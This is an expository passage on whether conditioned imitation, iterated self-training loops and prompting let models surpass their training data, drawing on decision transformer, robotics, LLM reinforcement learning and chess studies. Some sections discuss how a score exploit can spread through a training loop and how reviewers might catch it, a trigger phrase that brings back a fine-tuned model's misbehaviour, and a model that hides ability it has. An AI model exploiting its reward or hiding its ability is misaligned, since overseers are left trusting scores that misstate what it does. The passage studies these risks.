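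The label is also only one cue among many. If the rest of a prompt strongly suggests a rude or careless author, that counts against the "good" label. Korbak and colleagues tested this by using another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. Conditional training held up much better than ordinary pretraining. On personal details, it did as badly after ten rounds as a model trained with labels only during fine-tuning did after one. But its scores kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues prompted one of their protected models with "You write insecure code", its general misbehaviour could return, although that sentence had never appeared in its training and didn't call for such behaviour.

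None of these experiments shows a model trained on labelled text writing anything better than the best text in its training data, and most could not have shown it. Much ordinary text already has a toxicity score close to zero, so a model can score better than the average text but has almost no room to score better than the best.

AlphaCode comes closer to a real test, because it competed against people on the platform that supplied much of its data. Over ten contests in December 2021, it placed on average in the top 54.3% of contestants. Its estimated rating was higher than that of 72% of recent users, so it probably outperformed many of the people it learned from, but it was far from the best of them. Even a better result would not have been due to the label alone, because AlphaCode was also trained with an offline reinforcement learning method and filtered huge numbers of attempts.

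Luo and colleagues offer the best argument that quality labels could help a model surpass its training data. A model that has seen some answers praised for being correct and others for being compact might, when asked, produce one that is both, even if no answer in its training data was. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfers separately. But asking a perfectly trained model for praised answers would only make answers that are rare in the data more common. Producing new kinds of answers would depend on the network generalizing in a way that their formula doesn't describe, and their main results compare the method with other kinds of training, not with the best answers in the data.

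## Repeated rounds on the model's own output, compared with reinforcement learning

Conditioning a trained model can make rare good results more common, but only up to a point. An operator can go further by letting the model act, recording the results and training it again on them. Good results that were rare in the first dataset become common in the second, so the operator can then condition on even better ones. Repeating this process removes many of the limits of a fixed dataset, but it makes the method much more like reinforcement learning.

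### How the loop works

Suppose a network trained on human boat races usually scores about 600 points. The operator asks for 650 and runs a thousand new races. Some boats reach 650, a few reach 700 through luck or a small variation that works, and many fall short. A program labels each race with the score it actually earned and adds it to the archive, so the races that fell short serve as examples of lower scores. The network then trains again, and the operator asks for 700.

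The first upside-down reinforcement learning agents, built by Srivastava and colleagues, worked this way. They started with random actions and kept their highest-scoring episodes in memory. The deadline in each new command was the average length of the best recent episodes, and the requested return was a random number between those episodes' average return and one standard deviation above it. If the best episodes averaged 600 points with a standard deviation of 40, the next requested return would fall between 600 and 640.

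Repeated rounds also raise the limit on how far conditioning can move a policy. If the operator asks in each round for a result that one run in 20 achieves, one round can make an action at most 20 times as probable, but four rounds can make it up to 160,000 times as probable.

Repetition can also correct for luck. Take a task with a single decision, and suppose that each round trains a perfect learner only on the runs from the round before. If $E$ is the requested result, the policy after $n$ rounds is

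$$\pi_n(a) \propto \beta(a)\,P(E \mid a)^n.$$

In the second small game described earlier, where the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, one round of conditioning on success gets stuck at an even split. Further rounds do much better:

| Policy | Chooses the good action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded players | 10% | 0.18 |
| After one round | 50% | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 90% | 0.82 |
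| After three rounds | 98.8% | 0.89 |

Nobody estimated the value of either action. But lucky runs of the bad action mostly fail to repeat, so it loses ground each round.

For scores of 0 or 1, this update is identical to *reward-weighted regression*, an older reinforcement learning method that copies each action with a weight equal to the return that followed. The two methods differ when more scores are possible. In the first small game, the safe option always gives 0.9 points and the gamble has a small chance of giving 1. Starting from an even split, reward-weighted regression chooses the safe option 90% of the time after one round, because it weights the options by their average returns. If the loop requests exactly 1 point every time, it records only gambles after the first round, so it can't return to the safe option. If it requests at least 0.9 points, the safe option's share rises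 to 91% after one round and 99% after two.

### The online decision transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, applied the loop to a model that had already trained on a fixed dataset, and filled its memory with the best trajectories from that dataset. In each round, the model ran one new episode, which replaced the oldest in memory, and then trained on the updated memory for 300 steps. They also required the policy to maintain a minimum amount of randomness so that it kept trying different actions. They relabelled each episode with its actual return, and without this step performance soon levelled off at a mediocre score.

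They gave the model 200,000 steps of practice and did the same for IQL, the value-based method from the earlier comparisons. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Online decision transformer, before and after | IQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 → 97.5 | 63.8 → 66.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.9 → 76.9 | 73.7 → 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 → 42.2 | 47.4 → 47.4 |
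| AntMaze, smallest maze | 53.1 → 88.5 | 87.1 → 89.5 |

Across eight locomotion datasets, the transformer gained about nine times as much from practice as IQL did. However, the transformer started from a lower average, and over 60% of its gain came from the Hopper dataset in the first row. Their final averages were similar, at 75.6 for the transformer and 74.7 for IQL. On HalfCheetah, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no prior data reached 55.7 in the same number of steps, well above both methods' scores on that task.

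Zheng and colleagues asked for twice an expert's return throughout, rather than raising the request gradually. On Hopper, this worked better than asking for a percentile of the returns in memory. Among the percentiles they tried, higher ones did better. Requests far above twice the expert's return gave slightly lower and more erratic scores.

Training on its own output also made the Hopper model less sensitive to the requested return. Before this training, the return it achieved rose with the requested return over most of the range. Afterwards, even a very low request produced nearly the best return the model could achieve. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. After enough rounds, the requested return may therefore have little effect on a return-conditioned model, making it similar in this respect to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which takes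 no target return.

The loop can stall if the original data are poor. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) show this in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, using a task where the agent picks one number between −1 and 1. The best choice is 0, which scores 1 point, but the recordings contain only choices near −1, which score about 0, and choices near 1, which score about −1. When asked for a high score, the online decision transformer has no example to follow, and it can't tell from its attempts which way to move. A standard reinforcement learner quickly finds the peak because it learns how changing the action affects the score. A return-conditioned model learns only which actions go with each requested score.

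In their tests, slowly raising the requested return didn't solve the problem well, but adding a small reinforcement learning term to the training loss did, especially after training on low-scoring data. That term pushes the policy directly toward actions with higher estimated value.

There is little evidence that a decision transformer can learn well from practice alone. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no attempt to train one without first using a fixed dataset, and suggests that constantly changing data would make training unstable. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), the online decision transformer did worse on a set of small control problems than simple methods that learn a model of the environment one step at a time, and setting the requested return too high sometimes had catastrophic results.

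### Asking for a percentile and keeping human data

In 2022, writers on AI alignment forums proposed a more cautious loop. The model starts from human demonstrations, and the operator asks for a return at, say, the 95th percentile of recent runs. A fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, always comes from people. The writers hoped the model would improve gradually from human behaviour, giving people time to notice if it started doing something they didn't want.

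A percentile is a sensible target because one extraordinary score barely moves it. Suppose one of 10,000 runs finds an exploit, a way to score far more points than the designers intended. The exploit is one of 500 examples of a top-5% result, but it is the only example of the best score on record, so the network may copy it at once if the operator asks for that score.

The exploit can still spread quickly. A perfect learner asked for a top-5% result would use the exploit in 0.2% of its runs, so the next 10,000 runs would contain 20 examples. All 20 would be in the top 500, which would raise the rate to 4%. The rate would reach 80% one round later and 100% the round after that.

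Keeping human runs as half of the training data barely delays this. With 5,000 human runs and 5,000 new ones in each round, the exploit's share goes from 0.2% to 2%, then 20%, then 100%. By the last round, half the data still shows normal human behaviour, but none of those runs are in the top 5%. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep human runs in the part of the data that the request selects, but that would also hold back legitimate improvements.

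This calculation assumes that the exploit works every time and that each round replaces all the model's own runs. Replacing stored runs one at a time would slow the spread, while a large network might speed it up by generalizing from a single example. Either way, reviewers have a good chance of catching the exploit only if they look at the best-scoring runs. After the first round, it appears in 20 of the 10,000 runs, and all 20 are in the top 500, where a careful reviewer could easily find it.

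### When the rounds converge

The one-decision game converges neatly because every run has the same request. In practice, agents often work under many requests, and training pools the results. Suppose an agent in the second small game practises equally with requests for 1 point and for 0 points. In the runs with a request for 0, the bad action sometimes succeeds by luck, and the network keeps learning from those successes. However long the loop continues, a request for 1 produces the good action only 90% of the time, and the agent averages 0.82 points out of a possible 0.9. If the good action always succeeded and the bad one always failed, a single round would be enough to make a request for 1 always produce the good action.

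In 2022, Štrupl and several co-authors showed that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge when outcomes involve chance. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment. They treat the decision transformer as essentially one round of the loop and the online decision transformer as the loop with added randomness.

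Real environments usually have at least a little noise, so performance near the deterministic case matters more. After any finite number of rounds, performance changes smoothly as a little noise enters a deterministic environment, so the damage is small, but this doesn't show whether extra rounds reduce it. For unlimited rounds, Štrupl and colleagues prove near-optimal behaviour in two special cases, one of which requires the noise-free version of the task to have a single optimal policy. They also prove a general result for a modified loop that mixes some uniformly random behaviour into each new policy. This closely resembles the randomness requirement in the online decision transformer.

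If the environment is already substantially random, a tiny change in the odds can change performance abruptly, as examples from Štrupl and colleagues show. Their analysis assumes a finite set of situations, unlimited data and a network that learns perfectly, so their guarantees do not transfer directly to a real model. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their own algorithm is guaranteed to converge.

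### Robots that learn from practice

The main recent use of the loop is in robotics. The company Physical Intelligence builds models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models learn mostly from demonstrations by people operating the robots remotely. The company points out that a robot trained to copy its own past behaviour would repeat its mistakes, so practice is useful only if something distinguishes the good parts of that behaviour from the bad.

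Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) do this in *π\*0.6* with a method called Recap. They first train a network to estimate how many steps remain before the robot finishes its task, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain in folding a shirt and, ten steps later, that 85 remain. The robot has made 15 steps of progress in ten, so its recent actions have an advantage of +5. If the shirt had slipped and the estimate had risen to 110, the advantage would be −20.

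A cut-off chosen for each task converts the advantage into a text label, positive or negative. The robot's policy trains on all the data and learns to predict actions from the images, the instruction and the label. When the robot works, its input always includes the positive label, and it doesn't need the network used to estimate the advantage.

Practice adds three kinds of data to the original demonstrations: the robot's own attempts, human judgments of whether each attempt succeeded, and corrections from operators who take over during a mistake. Corrections always get the positive label. After each batch of practice, both networks train on everything collected so far, starting from their original pretrained versions to avoid drift.

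This label has a better theoretical basis than a raw return. If $I$ means that an action's advantage exceeds the cut-off, the policy can take the form

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $\beta$ is here a number that sets the strength of conditioning. At $\beta = 1$, this is ordinary conditioning. With accurate advantages, the new policy does at least as well on average as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas conditioning on a raw return can do much worse than plain cloning. Amin and colleagues warn that a large $\beta$ can push the robot toward extreme, aggressive movements, and they mostly use 1.

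On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. In a separate test on T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised completions per hour by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, and the rate fell after the first round before doubling in the second. A robot that often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

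Recap also beat two other ways of using the same data, PPO and a method that gives good actions more weight in training. The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because it normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and Amin and colleagues had to restrict its updates tightly to keep it stable. Their 2026 conference version adds a test that trains only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts. Results on T-shirts and shorts were worse, so those attempts contributed to the gain.

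These results show improvement over a model trained on demonstrations, which is easier to achieve than outperforming the best human operator. Amin and colleagues aim to exceed the speed and reliability of remote operation, but their main comparisons are between versions of the policy. They also describe the robot's exploration as fairly naive because it relies on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions.

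Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) learned from many kinds of data, including recordings made during Recap training, with labels for the speed and quality of each attempt. When asked for fast, high-quality work, it matched the success rates of the separate Recap models on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster. A single conditioned imitator can therefore reproduce what several models learned from practice. But π0.7 was trained on recordings from that practice, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached the same level from human demonstrations alone.

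The same model also folded laundry on a type of robot that never folds laundry in the training data. It succeeded about as often as experienced operators using that robot for the first time. This is better evidence of recombination, although the model only matched people who were new to the robot.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This could teach the model to solve new problems, or it could only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

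In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as $k$ increased.

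An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 95% but drops the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 10.5% to 47.5%. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied mostly favors solutions the base model could already produce. They found that imitating a stronger model, however, can add new ones. One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which pass@k alone can't rule out. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning on hard problems.

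Longer training produced a different result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. They used a KL penalty to limit how far the model moved from a reference model, which they periodically reset. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model was weak, and some mathematics tasks still showed the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

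Part of the disagreement is about what counts as something the base model can already do. A language model gives almost every text some probability. If a correct proof has a one-in-a-trillion chance, the base model can produce it in theory but is very unlikely to in practice. Ten rounds of training that each multiply the probability by 20 could make such a proof common. But the model must produce partial or easier successes along the way, because training can't reinforce an attempt that never occurs. Longer training on varied problems gives it more chances to do so.

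Some of the gain from reinforcement learning is available without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw whole answers from a sharpened version of the base model,

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

If one answer is twice as probable as another, with $\alpha = 4$ it becomes 16 times as probable. Sharpening whole answers differs from choosing the most probable next word, because a probable next word may lead only to improbable answers. The method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the more probable versions. On several single-attempt tests of mathematics, programming and science, it scored close to models trained with GRPO and sometimes higher, and it lost less variety across attempts.

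This supports the view that the base model already contains much of what short reinforcement learning runs bring out. But sharpening takes extra computation for every answer, and it can only favour answers that are likely under the model. If a common mistake is more likely than the correct answer, sharpening will make that mistake more frequent. A program that checks answers can correct this if the model sometimes gets the answer right.

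*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) brings conditioning and reinforcement learning even closer together. A model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. A second copy of the model, given this feedback, assigns a probability to each word of the original attempt. The first copy is then trained to match those probabilities without seeing the feedback. In effect, the model learns to behave by default as it does when given feedback.

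Most reinforcement learning on checked answers gives one score to a whole attempt, but in this method the second copy can indicate which words were mistakes. The method learned from fewer attempts than strong GRPO-style baselines and reached higher accuracy on tasks including competitive programming. It doesn't need a separate teacher, but the model must be able to recognize its mistakes once it has the feedback.

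### What the laboratories use

Laboratories say they train their reasoning models with explicit reinforcement learning. OpenAI states this in its system card for GPT-5 (2025), and DeepSeek gives much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with GRPO directly after pretraining, using rules to check its answers. The model's success rate on a difficult mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

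The final R1 model also used imitation. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on a small set of worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. They collected about 600,000 accepted reasoning examples from the resulting model, fine-tuned the base model on these and other data, and applied reinforcement learning again. This second fine-tuning is a round of filtered imitation, much like cloning the best boat races. DeepSeek also found that a smaller model did better by imitating R1's solutions than by going through reinforcement learning itself. As with *π0.7*, imitation worked well after reinforcement learning had produced good examples to imitate.

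### Whether the loop is "without reinforcement learning"

The description is fair for a model that trains once on a fixed archive and then receives a high target, but not for the loop. In each round of the loop, the model acts, the results are scored, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The loss function is still ordinary prediction, but the choice of data now favors high-scoring actions, as the loss does in other reinforcement learning methods. When scores are 0 or 1 and the request is fixed, one of those methods makes exactly the same update.

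The developers of these methods mostly class them as reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues call the online decision transformer a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the "R" in Recap stands for reinforcement learning. *ExToken* (2026), a paper from outside the Recap project, classes Recap as offline reinforcement learning that avoids explicit policy gradients, the usual technique of adjusting weights directly to raise the expected score. Avoiding policy gradients makes training simpler and lets a model learn from old attempts and failures, but the model can still find an exploit through practice and learn to prefer it.

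The loop can still be gentler than other reinforcement learning if the operator makes modest requests, uses few rounds and checks the best-scoring runs before training on them. But the operator has to impose these restraints, and they slow the improvement that could take the model past its demonstrators, since every new behaviour has to appear in the model's own runs before the next round can make it common.

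## Prompting a language model to predict a better-than-human author

A user may be able to ask a language model for excellent work without quality labels in its training text or further training. The user writes the opening of a document that only an excellent author would have written, then lets the model continue it. Forum writers in 2022, and Hubinger and colleagues in 2023, examined this as a way to get useful research from a predictive model. The result depends on what the model infers from the opening and on whether it can do the work.

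### A prompt as an observation

Hubinger and colleagues compare a model's training data to the output of a camera. People write about some of what happens in the world, and a program collects part of that writing. The model receives only the collected text, but predicting it well requires some grasp of what produced it, such as who wrote it, when, and for whom.

A prompt acts as one more picture from the camera. If $w$ stands for a possible source, meaning an author and the author's circumstances, an ideal predictor continues the prompt according to

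$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{text} \mid w, \text{prompt}).$$

A prompt changes how probable each possible source of the text is, and the model predicts what those sources would write next. The model can also infer earlier events from later ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday. Similarly, a prompt written as the opening of a successful project's final report implies the years of work behind it.

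Adding a respected institute's name to a prompt's heading can make a model likely to predict a specialist author but still unlikely to predict a correct proof. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 documents that claim to prove a famous conjecture, 950 by amateurs and 50 by specialists. Only one, by a specialist, is correct. The institute's name appears on 40 of the specialists' documents, including the correct one, and on 10 of the amateurs'. Adding the name to the prompt raises the chance that the model predicts a specialist from 5% to 80%, but it raises the chance of a correct proof only from 0.1% to 2%, because nearly all the specialists' proofs are wrong too.

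*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), one of the early forum posts, builds on the idea of a writer known as Janus that a predictive model can simulate many kinds of author. Its most ambitious suggestion is to have a model simulate a superhuman researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The post argues that this may be safer than optimization because the model returns likely continuations, not extreme ones. A prompt about getting a lot of paperclips would lead to a story about someone buying them in a shop, not to a plan for turning everything into paperclips. (How far that argument holds is a question for later.)

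### One title, two headings

Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 that had also been trained on human feedback. They set it to always choose the most probable next word. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, then made general remarks about defining goals and ethical frameworks. This is a sensible prediction, since a document with that title almost certainly wouldn't contain a solution.

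Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center). This time, the continuation described the report as presenting a full solution and outlined what it would cover. They take this as at least an apparent attempt at a solution, and as a sign that describing a situation with better researchers can produce better work.

The evidence is thin. Each output was their first try, so they didn't pick the best of many, but they had only one sample per heading. The continuation they print is an introduction that claims a solution without giving one, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

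The heading also didn't seem to work on davinci, a base model. It worked on a model further trained to do what users ask, which may have treated the heading as a clearer request for an attempt rather than as evidence about who was writing.

### Fiction, jokes and other prompts

Even if a prompt rules out evasive essays, an astonishing document could have other explanations. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a definitive alignment textbook, complete with endorsements, would make a good April Fools' post. They suggest describing more observations in the prompt, which could show the textbook still online on several different days, none of them April 1, along with detailed technical reviews, news reports, and endorsements that researchers have signed cryptographically.

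Developers could help by marking every training document with its date and web address, which would let a user place the textbook on a reliable site. The web-address experiments of Gao and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that models can use this kind of information.

But each added detail also makes the whole scene less likely. The training text contains prompts that people wrote for language models, so if a prompt describes something improbable enough, the best explanation may be that somebody made it up to get an answer out of a model. The most likely continuation is then more of the prompt, such as further instructions.

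Hubinger and colleagues see little hope of hiding from a capable model that it is reading a prompt. They would prefer a model that recognizes the prompt but still continues it as if the scene it describes were real. They are unsure whether training would produce such a model but think it plausible. They expect developers to work on the problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

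### Text that claims to come from the future

Another idea is to put a future date on the document, since some of the work people most want doesn't exist yet. A post dated 2050 could reflect decades of progress. Given that date, a model might predict the real future, working out how research would develop by 2050, or it might predict a *counterfactual present*, in which somebody writes a post today and gives it a false date. All the training text predates the model, so it includes plenty of invented documents with future dates but no genuine ones.

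Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking another version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its answers were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as midterm election results in an odd-numbered year. They weakly favour the view that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They originally included an example of a future date improving the output, but removed it when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

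Training could make real predictions more likely. Developers could train the model on text in date order, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has seen. They could also label each document with its date, then ask the model for a document with a later date. Both methods depend on the model generalizing from short gaps or past dates to a distant year.

It isn't clear that predicting future text is better than predicting present-day text. A model predicting present-day text will write only what somebody today could plausibly write, so it may not show an ability that no living author has. But there will probably be many more AI authors in the future, and their work may not be safe to read.

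### Observed success and real success

Stating in a prompt that a solution is correct doesn't guarantee that the model will write a correct one. Suppose the prompt includes a company's announcement that it has solved the alignment problem. The company may have succeeded, or it may have made a mistake that nobody noticed, and the announcement is consistent with both. A perfect predictor would therefore sometimes write out the mistaken solution, along with everything that made it convincing.

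Adding observations to the prompt can make mistakes less likely. For example, the prompt could describe the work as checked by ten independent experts. This helps if experts in the field can usually find mistakes, as they can in mathematics. In a young field without agreed tests, all ten may share the same blind spot, and the prompt then selects work that persuades experts whether or not it is correct. The scorers that label training text cause a similar problem.

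### What "max human" means

In principle, the method can produce anything a person or group might plausibly have written. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *max human* for the upper end of this range, which is the ideal five-year group effort mentioned earlier.

The limit comes from the researchers' decision to have the model predict only people. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will need only abilities below that limit, and that people can use those models to learn how to align the next ones.

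Prompting a model for five years of a team's research also works only if the model can work out what the team would have found. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. A user could prompt for less and less likely achievements, measure the quality of the output, and stop when it no longer improves. This resembles tuning the target return of a decision transformer and has the same drawback. Somebody has to be able to measure quality, which may be the hardest part when the output is a solution to an open research problem.

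Forum writers in 2022 suggested smaller requests that stay close to the present. A user could ask the model for the contents of an alignment forum five years in the future, or ask what researchers at that time wish they had worked on instead. The user could also run many such prompts in parallel, each on a different part of a problem.

This works less well for research in which every step depends on the one before. If a user tells the model that five years of predicted research has already been published today, the prompt describes a very strange world in which years of progress appeared overnight. Sceptics on the forums also doubted that any model could simulate years of history with a reasonable amount of computation. The proposal only needs predictions as good as a simulation's, but nobody knows how much computation those would take either.

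### Asking for work that a machine can check

Another forum proposal from 2022 is a prompt meant to specify an author who is better than any human. It introduces a researcher called Alice and lists difficult theorems she has proved. The list makes it less likely that Alice is merely overconfident, but if mathematicians have already proved all the theorems, she may be no better than the best of them. So the prompt also includes famous open problems and a statement that a proof-checking program has accepted her solutions. The user doesn't have to know the proofs, because the prompt describes only the program's verdict. The user then asks Alice about alignment.

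The report of the program's verdict is only an observation, which somebody in the imagined world could have faked. Under the proposal, the user therefore first asks Alice to write out some of her proofs, then runs them through a real proof checker.

Unlike the prompt, the real checker rejects every invalid proof, whoever the model was predicting. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, a thousand independent attempts will include at least one about 63% of the time, and the checker will find it. If the model can't write a valid proof, the prompt will still make its attempts look like the work of a genius, but the checker will reject all of them.

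A valid proof would show real ability in mathematics, but not that the model's advice on alignment is equally good, since nobody has a program to check that advice. Hubinger and colleagues note that people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI, so the method covers only a small part of the outputs the proposal is meant to produce.

### Whether predicting people takes more than human ability

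What people could have written doesn't have to limit what a model can do. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it. He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer can produce a line easily by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict what follows 8,633, however, a model has to factor it into 89 × 97, and nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are large enough.

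Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though the difference is less extreme. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment showed, which even its author may not have been able to predict. A lyricist can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. Mistakes can be hard to predict too, because different people make different ones. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person by guessing that person's errors, but need not be as error-prone herself.

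Yudkowsky concludes that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several commenters accepted this but disputed the reasoning. One objected to his claim that the model's task is harder than being a human, since being a human has no top score either and more capable people do better at it. Another objection was that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a particular system will reach. This objection is fair, and Yudkowsky himself writes that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers and that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many ways. His argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level but doesn't show that any model will exceed that level.

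Even if predicting text takes more skill than writing it, a user may not be able to draw on the extra skill. A model that perfectly predicts a mediocre essay writes a mediocre essay, however much skill the prediction took. A prompt might avoid this problem if its continuation doesn't depend on the author's ability, as with a list of primes. A description of an experiment is normally followed by a report of the result, which also doesn't depend on how clever the author was. A strong enough predictor might therefore report the correct result of an experiment that nobody has run, even if the prompt doesn't mention a superhuman author. It might also report a result that is merely typical of published papers.

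### Chess models that take a rating as input

Chess allows a cleaner test of prompting a model to predict a better author, because game records include ratings that measure the players' skill. These ratings usually use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. Each game began with the two players' ratings. The team represented a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned inputs, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000:

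$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

A request for a rating of 2500 is thus a mix of 20% weak and 80% strong. This lets the model learn from games at nearby ratings when there are few at the requested one.

The team tested several versions of Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The best version's strength differed from its opponents' by only 49 points on average, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. It played about as well as opponents rated 2500, who are stronger than 99.6% of Lichess players.

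But that version used search as well as the requested rating. Before each move, it explored about 50 possible continuations on average and favoured those that seemed likely to win, according to an estimate Allie had learned from the results of human games. Methods without this search matched 2500-rated opponents substantially less well, probably because strong players calculate before they move, and a network without search has to predict the outcome of that calculation in one pass. Even with search, Allie's measured strength was within the range of its data, since the scale it learned runs up to 3000.

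*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess model that takes written requests, such as "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". The model first learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, and then from descriptions of playing style. Requests strongly affected its style. A prompt to castle queenside raised the share of games in which it did so from 13% to 94%.

The main strength figures come from play without a prompt. The model scored 1837 before it learned to follow descriptions and 1797 afterwards. The strongest related model scored 1890 after further training on games between players rated at least 2200, so its advantage came from better data. These ratings are on the scale of the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings, so we can't tell from them whether any of these models played better than the people in its data.

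Badanin also describes how a request for style can backfire. A model told to attack no matter what and sacrifice material may give up its pieces without a plan and lose to an accurate opponent. Good players sacrifice pieces when they have calculated that it will work, and a prompt doesn't do that calculation for the model.

The models in *Transcendence*, discussed earlier, are the clearest case in these chess experiments of models exceeding the ratings of the players they learned from, and they did so without being asked for a high rating. They took no rating as input and played the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this can work when each expert is good at something different. Suppose three experts answer questions with four possible answers, and each always answers a different third of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Each expert gets 50% right. On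 every question, the correct answer has a probability of 50% averaged across the experts, and each wrong answer has about 17%, so a model that always picks the most probable answer gets everything right.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a model can surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Playing the most probable move removes noise. Asking for a high rating is closer to selection, since it favours the strongest players' moves. Neither method creates a skill that the data lacks. A prompt that names a single excellent author could lose some of the benefit of combining experts if the model also predicts that author's gaps.

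### Ability that a request can hide

A model that plays badly may lack the ability to play better, or it may have the ability and not use it. A better prompt can help only in the second case. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this difference with Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves at eleven rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

In more than a million collected positions, Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. Simple classifiers trained to read the model's internal state detected 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy on average. Their accuracy hardly changed with the requested rating. When Maia-2 predicted a beginner's blunder, its internal state still contained the information about the threat.

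Next, the team tried to recover the better moves while leaving the requested rating low. In one test, they strengthened the internal signals associated with the relevant feature. In another, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the model's weights. The table shows how often the model chose the best move:

| Requested rating | Original model | Strengthened signals | Retrained last layer |
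|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Strengthening random signals raised the lowest score only to 16.3%, so the choice of signals mattered. Most of the gain remained when the team trained the last layer only on internal states from the highest rating level and then used it at lower levels. This suggests that much of what the model needed was already there, rather than newly learned from retraining on correct moves.

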